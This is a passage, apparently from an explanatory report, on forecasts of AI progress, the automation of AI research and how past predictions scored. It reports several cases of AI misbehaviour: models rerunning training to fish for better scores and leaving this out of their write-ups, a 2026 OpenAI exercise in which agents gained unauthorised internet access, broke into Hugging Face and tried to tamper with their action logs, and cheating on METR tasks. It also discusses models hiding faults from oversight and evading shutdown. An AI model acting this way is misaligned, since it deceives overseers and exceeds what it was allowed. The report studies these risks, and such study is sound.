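Data could also run short, since the amount of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided this problem by having models generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. This works because answers in those fields are quick to check, unlike many in biology. AI research falls in between, since an agent can measure in minutes whether a program runs faster but may need much longer to find out whether a research idea was good.

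Some tasks may also resist automation. If people still have to do 5% of the work and can't do it any faster, research can't go more than 20 times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Theoretical work cited by Chan and colleagues suggests that explosive growth is still possible if automation spreads to the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues have no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will slow research.

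Finally, the largest training runs can last three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. From the third doubling onwards, companies would need to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or learn to train new ones much faster. Both are possible to some extent, but the assumption that nothing slows progress becomes harder to believe with each doubling.

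### Tests of original research

Chan and colleagues' argument depends on AI systems doing all of AI research, including the parts with no obvious measure of success. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two studies from 2026 found much the same division in practice.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a new training method without internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

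Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, or 35% on a more generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned it only in passing, and Sol didn't mention it at all.

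Owen and Bye then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest, with a method based on part of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Since both models had probably seen the method already, their results are a poor test of inventiveness, but they do suggest that carrying out a good idea is still difficult.

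Comparing a model with one successful paper is a demanding test, because many human attempts to invent a training method also fail, and those failures are rarely published. A model could fall well short of SDPO and still match an ordinary researcher with the same resources.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had one of each paper's original authors review the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model designed for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for experiments.

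The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' own collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches, dismissed them all within 14 hours, and concluded that no approach of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

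AI reviewers had pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think models might improve rapidly if companies trained them against an AI reviewer that reliably recognises good research. They can't tell whether these reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about them.

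A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although that model used its whole budget in just over two days. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest systems. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may also have affected its score in Owen and Bye's test.

The study has other weaknesses. It covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Several of the study's lead researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, were already known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence. They disclose this and have published the reviews, but they chose the questions.

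Agents do much better when they have a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In one such contest, described by Prime Intellect, agents try to reach a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. They can test thousands of changes and keep the ones that help, without having to decide what is worth studying.

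How much these failures matter for acceleration depends on how much of a frontier company's progress comes from this kind of measurable improvement. If most of it does, agents could speed up AI development considerably even while they still write bad papers. If progress depends on occasional new ideas, human judgement will remain a bottleneck until models improve at it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the proportion. Epoch AI has begun to divide AI research into more than sixty tasks and rate how far current systems automate each one. Repeating these ratings would show whether the hard tasks are being automated too or just becoming a larger share of the remaining work.

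Together, the two studies are good evidence that AI research was not fully automated in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with stronger models.

### From faster progress to danger

Neither time horizons nor *r* measures whether an AI system will do what people want. If AI research did accelerate, medical treatments could arrive years earlier, but the risk of catastrophe could also increase. Chan and colleagues base their case for danger on a difference in speed. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Government oversight has the same problem if AI systems change faster than officials can study them.

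They also worry about oversight inside the companies. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will understand it well enough to notice mistakes, and a misaligned system could pass its faults on to its successors. The misleading write-ups in Owen and Bye's test show on a small scale why this matters. Today, such write-ups slow research because people have to check everything. A company racing its rivals might stop checking, which would remove the delay but increase the risk.

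Practical experience includes some serious misbehaviour. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents security exercises to complete separately. The agents set up a message board to coordinate, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This shows that current agents can cooperate in ways their developers didn't intend, but people found out and investigated. Whether such behaviour could lead to a permanent loss of control still depends on the questions about goals and power that divided Carlsmith from his critics.

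Chan and colleagues acknowledge reasons why acceleration might be less dangerous. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to prepare. It could also speed up safety research. Even generally superhuman systems would have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains.

Engineers may not be able to tell from daily use which of these outcomes is becoming more likely, because a model that has become safer could look the same as one that has become better at hiding its faults. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But if later models misbehave much less often, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

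## How past forecasts have turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the dates of some predictions about AI have passed. One of the largest sets of predictions comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts answered short-run questions as well as questions about extinction. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

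### The Brier score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome. For a forecast *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

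The score rewards people for giving their real opinion. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who answers *p* should expect to score

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term reflects luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the expected score.

Brier scores are hard to compare when people answered different questions, because some questions are easier than others. ForecastBench, a test of AI systems' forecasting, has this problem because it compares them with superforecasters who answered other questions in 2024. It adjusts the scores for difficulty, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) warns that each adjustment adds uncertainty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest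 in the result, but panellists in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) raised similar doubts. The panel's median forecast for when AI will beat the superforecasters' score was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. One respondent pointed out that ForecastBench tests several systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat that score by chance.

### The tournament's first results

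In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The tournament's experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The table also includes three tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The Brier scores treat each probability as a yes-or-no forecast.

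| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Both groups did worse on all four than someone who answered 50% every time. One such miss would prove little, since events with an 8.6% chance happen about once in every 12 tries. Four misses in the same direction are harder to put down to chance, but they aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and that affected all four.

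Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on topics such as climate technology, so the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that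 year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

Across the tournament as a whole, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

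The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100 were all close to zero. Neither sceptics nor people who expect disaster can therefore claim that better forecasters share their view. But most of the 38 questions used to measure accuracy had nothing to do with AI, so this is a weak test of who understands AI best.

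### Milestones in the AI Impacts survey

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when 39 tasks would be feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, if it chose to. The combined forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions included two in mathematics, labelled "Millennium Prize" and "Publishable math theorems" in the survey's chart.

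The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof came three years after the survey and at least seven years before the researchers' 50% date.

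The chart's labels shorten longer descriptions, and whether the proof counts depends on how much human help the full description allows. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof settles a question about what a company can achieve with AI, but it might not settle one about what AI can do alone.

If the 50% dates are accurate, about half of all milestones should arrive early, so a single early arrival doesn't refute a forecast, and a fair test has to count the whole list. Some of the nearer dates look cautious. Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune an open-source language model by itself by 2028, and agents were already running their own training experiments in Owen and Bye's 2026 test. Other tasks are harder to judge. Writing a machine-learning paper had one of the latest dates, and the reviewers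 in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected both of the papers that agents wrote.

AI researchers haven't always underestimated AI progress. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and the forecast moved later for 15 of them. This could be partly because the team kept every old task on the list, and respondents disagreed about whether AI could already do some of them.

### Time horizons in 2026

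In Wave 8 of LEAP, respondents predicted the longest 80% time horizon that an AI system would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The public's median forecast was already below that figure, and the other two medians were within half an hour of it, with more than seven months left in the forecast period. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the figure would be about 12 hours by the end of December. The panel's forecasts were probably much too low, although some people who answered in the last three days could have seen the new result.

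It is unclear how far short the forecasts fell, because METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and open-ended ones that depend on judgement. Its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one of the open-ended tasks, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Forecasters who predicted progress on the old tasks might not have expected the same progress on the new ones.

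In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March, an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had convinced her that this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, was 5 to 40 hours, which contains Cotra's whole range. Her forecast could be too high, about right or far too low, depending on how others choose to score cheating.

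Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an extrapolation that puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. The extrapolation converts scores on a different index, so it is not a METR measurement. Naam calculates that 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for tasks inside the company and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The panel's question was about METR's tasks, so these figures don't affect whether its forecast was right, but they suggest that even a correct benchmark forecast might be a poor guide to how AI performs in ordinary work.

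### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra also made ten predictions about specific tasks in 2026. For each of five subjects, she chose an easier task that she thought had about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed the predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

By then, AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. It had beaten a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might, and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got full marks. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game. It seemed close to making a short film, and Cotra couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed only one, producing a paper fit for a top mathematics or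 theoretical computer science journal, and some readers doubted that it could write up its results well enough.

If Cotra's probabilities were accurate, AI would be expected to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had completed three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones, which is close to that. Cotra nevertheless concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Ten tasks are too few to show whether her probabilities were too low. She had also chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make a task easier for AI.

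### The grading of "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes far more predictions with dates than most warnings about AI. The project has graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the forecast quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places one year after publication would happen after about 18 months.

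| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score had started at 72%, so it rose by 2.5 points, compared with 13 in the scenario. The overall grade depends on how such results are combined. Averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%, but the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was growing mostly as expected. The grade for time horizons also has two versions, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the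 pace in that graph and 104% of the pace in the corrected one.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that, as of August, reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. This shouldn't be read as a simple acceleration since February, because the calculation no longer included some older predictions, including the programming score. The update also listed clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, the leading companies' security was worse than the scenario assumed, and the survey used to track public attention to AI showed no rise.

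Several of the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 are nearly due. It predicts that AI will make AI software research 1.9 times as fast by then. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's scores on its own benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The exact match is partly luck, since the estimate is very uncertain and faster-rising scores are not the same as faster research. The scenario also predicts that the leading company will be worth $2.5 trillion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

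The time horizon is much further from the forecast. A model run at the scenario's speed predicts an 80% horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of the year. Even the generous extrapolation Naam cites gives less than a quarter of that.

The authors graded their own forecasts, so the grades carry less weight than an outsider's would, but the errors they admit make the exercise more credible than most. The scenario also moved faster than at least one author expected. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2030, rather than the scenario's 2027, and he now thinks 2030 looks about right.

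*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. An outside assessment, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

In both cases the graders could assess only the early part of the story. Correctly predicting a company's 2025 revenue is very little evidence of whether its models will turn against people once they are much more capable, which is the part of *AI 2027* that matters most for p(doom).

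### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists around 2025, when an American student who started medical school in 2016 could have qualified as one.

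Hinton had combined a forecast about what AI could do with advice that made sense only if hospitals replaced radiologists with it. Software now matches specialists at reading some kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors, and somebody has to take responsibility for a missed tumour. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He accepted that he had been wrong about the timing.

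Grace and colleagues tell their survey respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so that they don't confuse what AI can do with what people use it for. Cotra's birthday party example shows why the two are hard to separate. She thinks AI may already have all the abilities it needs to plan the party, but setting it up properly could take more effort and money than anybody wants to spend on a party. If nobody tries, a forecast about AI's abilities can look wrong because there was too little demand to test it.

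In 2025, AI progressed more slowly on one benchmark than forecasters expected, but customers took it up faster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to predict the year's AI progress. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the result was 81%, but they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly people will use it.

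### Why scores cannot settle the main dispute

The tournament's median estimates for extinction through AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. People will be able to score these forecasts only if humanity survives, in which case the experts' Brier score will be 0.0009 and the superforecasters' will be 0.00001, both excellent. If humanity dies out, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.99.

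Surviving the century would only slightly favour the superforecasters' estimate over the experts'. Survival has a 99.62% chance if the superforecasters are right and a 97% chance if the experts are, so it is 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' view. Someone who began the century thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should end it 50.7% confident in the lower one. To reach 95% confidence, they would need to see about 110 separate Earths all survive the same century.

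A forecast of a 99% chance of extinction by a fixed date would get a Brier score of 0.98 if the date passed safely, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. But people can score these forecasts only if humanity survives, so the scores will always favour whoever was least worried. The seven tournament participants who put the chance of extinction through AI at exactly zero would get a perfect score even if humanity had survived by luck.

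The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, which is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they predicted. But assuming AGI by 2070 raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 only to 1%, compared with 6% for the experts. Correcting the superforecasters' dates would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement.

### Indirect tests

Researchers can still score claims that lead up to an extinction forecast. For example, the adversarial collaboration asked whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If evaluators do find this, the two will get Brier scores of 0.56 and 0.98 respectively, where lower is better. If they don't, the scores will be 0.06 and 0.0001. A positive finding would be much stronger evidence than its absence,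 because it is 25 times as likely on the concerned participant's view, while its absence is only 1.3 times as likely on the sceptic's.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Relying on one person's declaration is a strange way to define AGI, but it avoids an argument about the threshold.

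Smaller AI disasters offer another test. LEAP's forecasts imply about a 15% chance of a disaster that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031. If several happened by then, forecasters would have good reason to think they had underestimated how often AI goes wrong. But they would still have to guess how the risk of such disasters relates to the risk of human extinction.

Forecasters who have taken all the available evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they are reacting too slowly. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, then to 2047 in 2023. One large change could be a reasonable response to an eventful year, and each survey reached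 different people, so these results aren't clear evidence of slow updating.

LEAP is better suited to this test because its panel stays the same. If its superforecasters keep raising their expectations of AI's importance until 2028, as they did in Wave 8, they will have been too slow to recognise it, though their low estimates of extinction risk could still be right.
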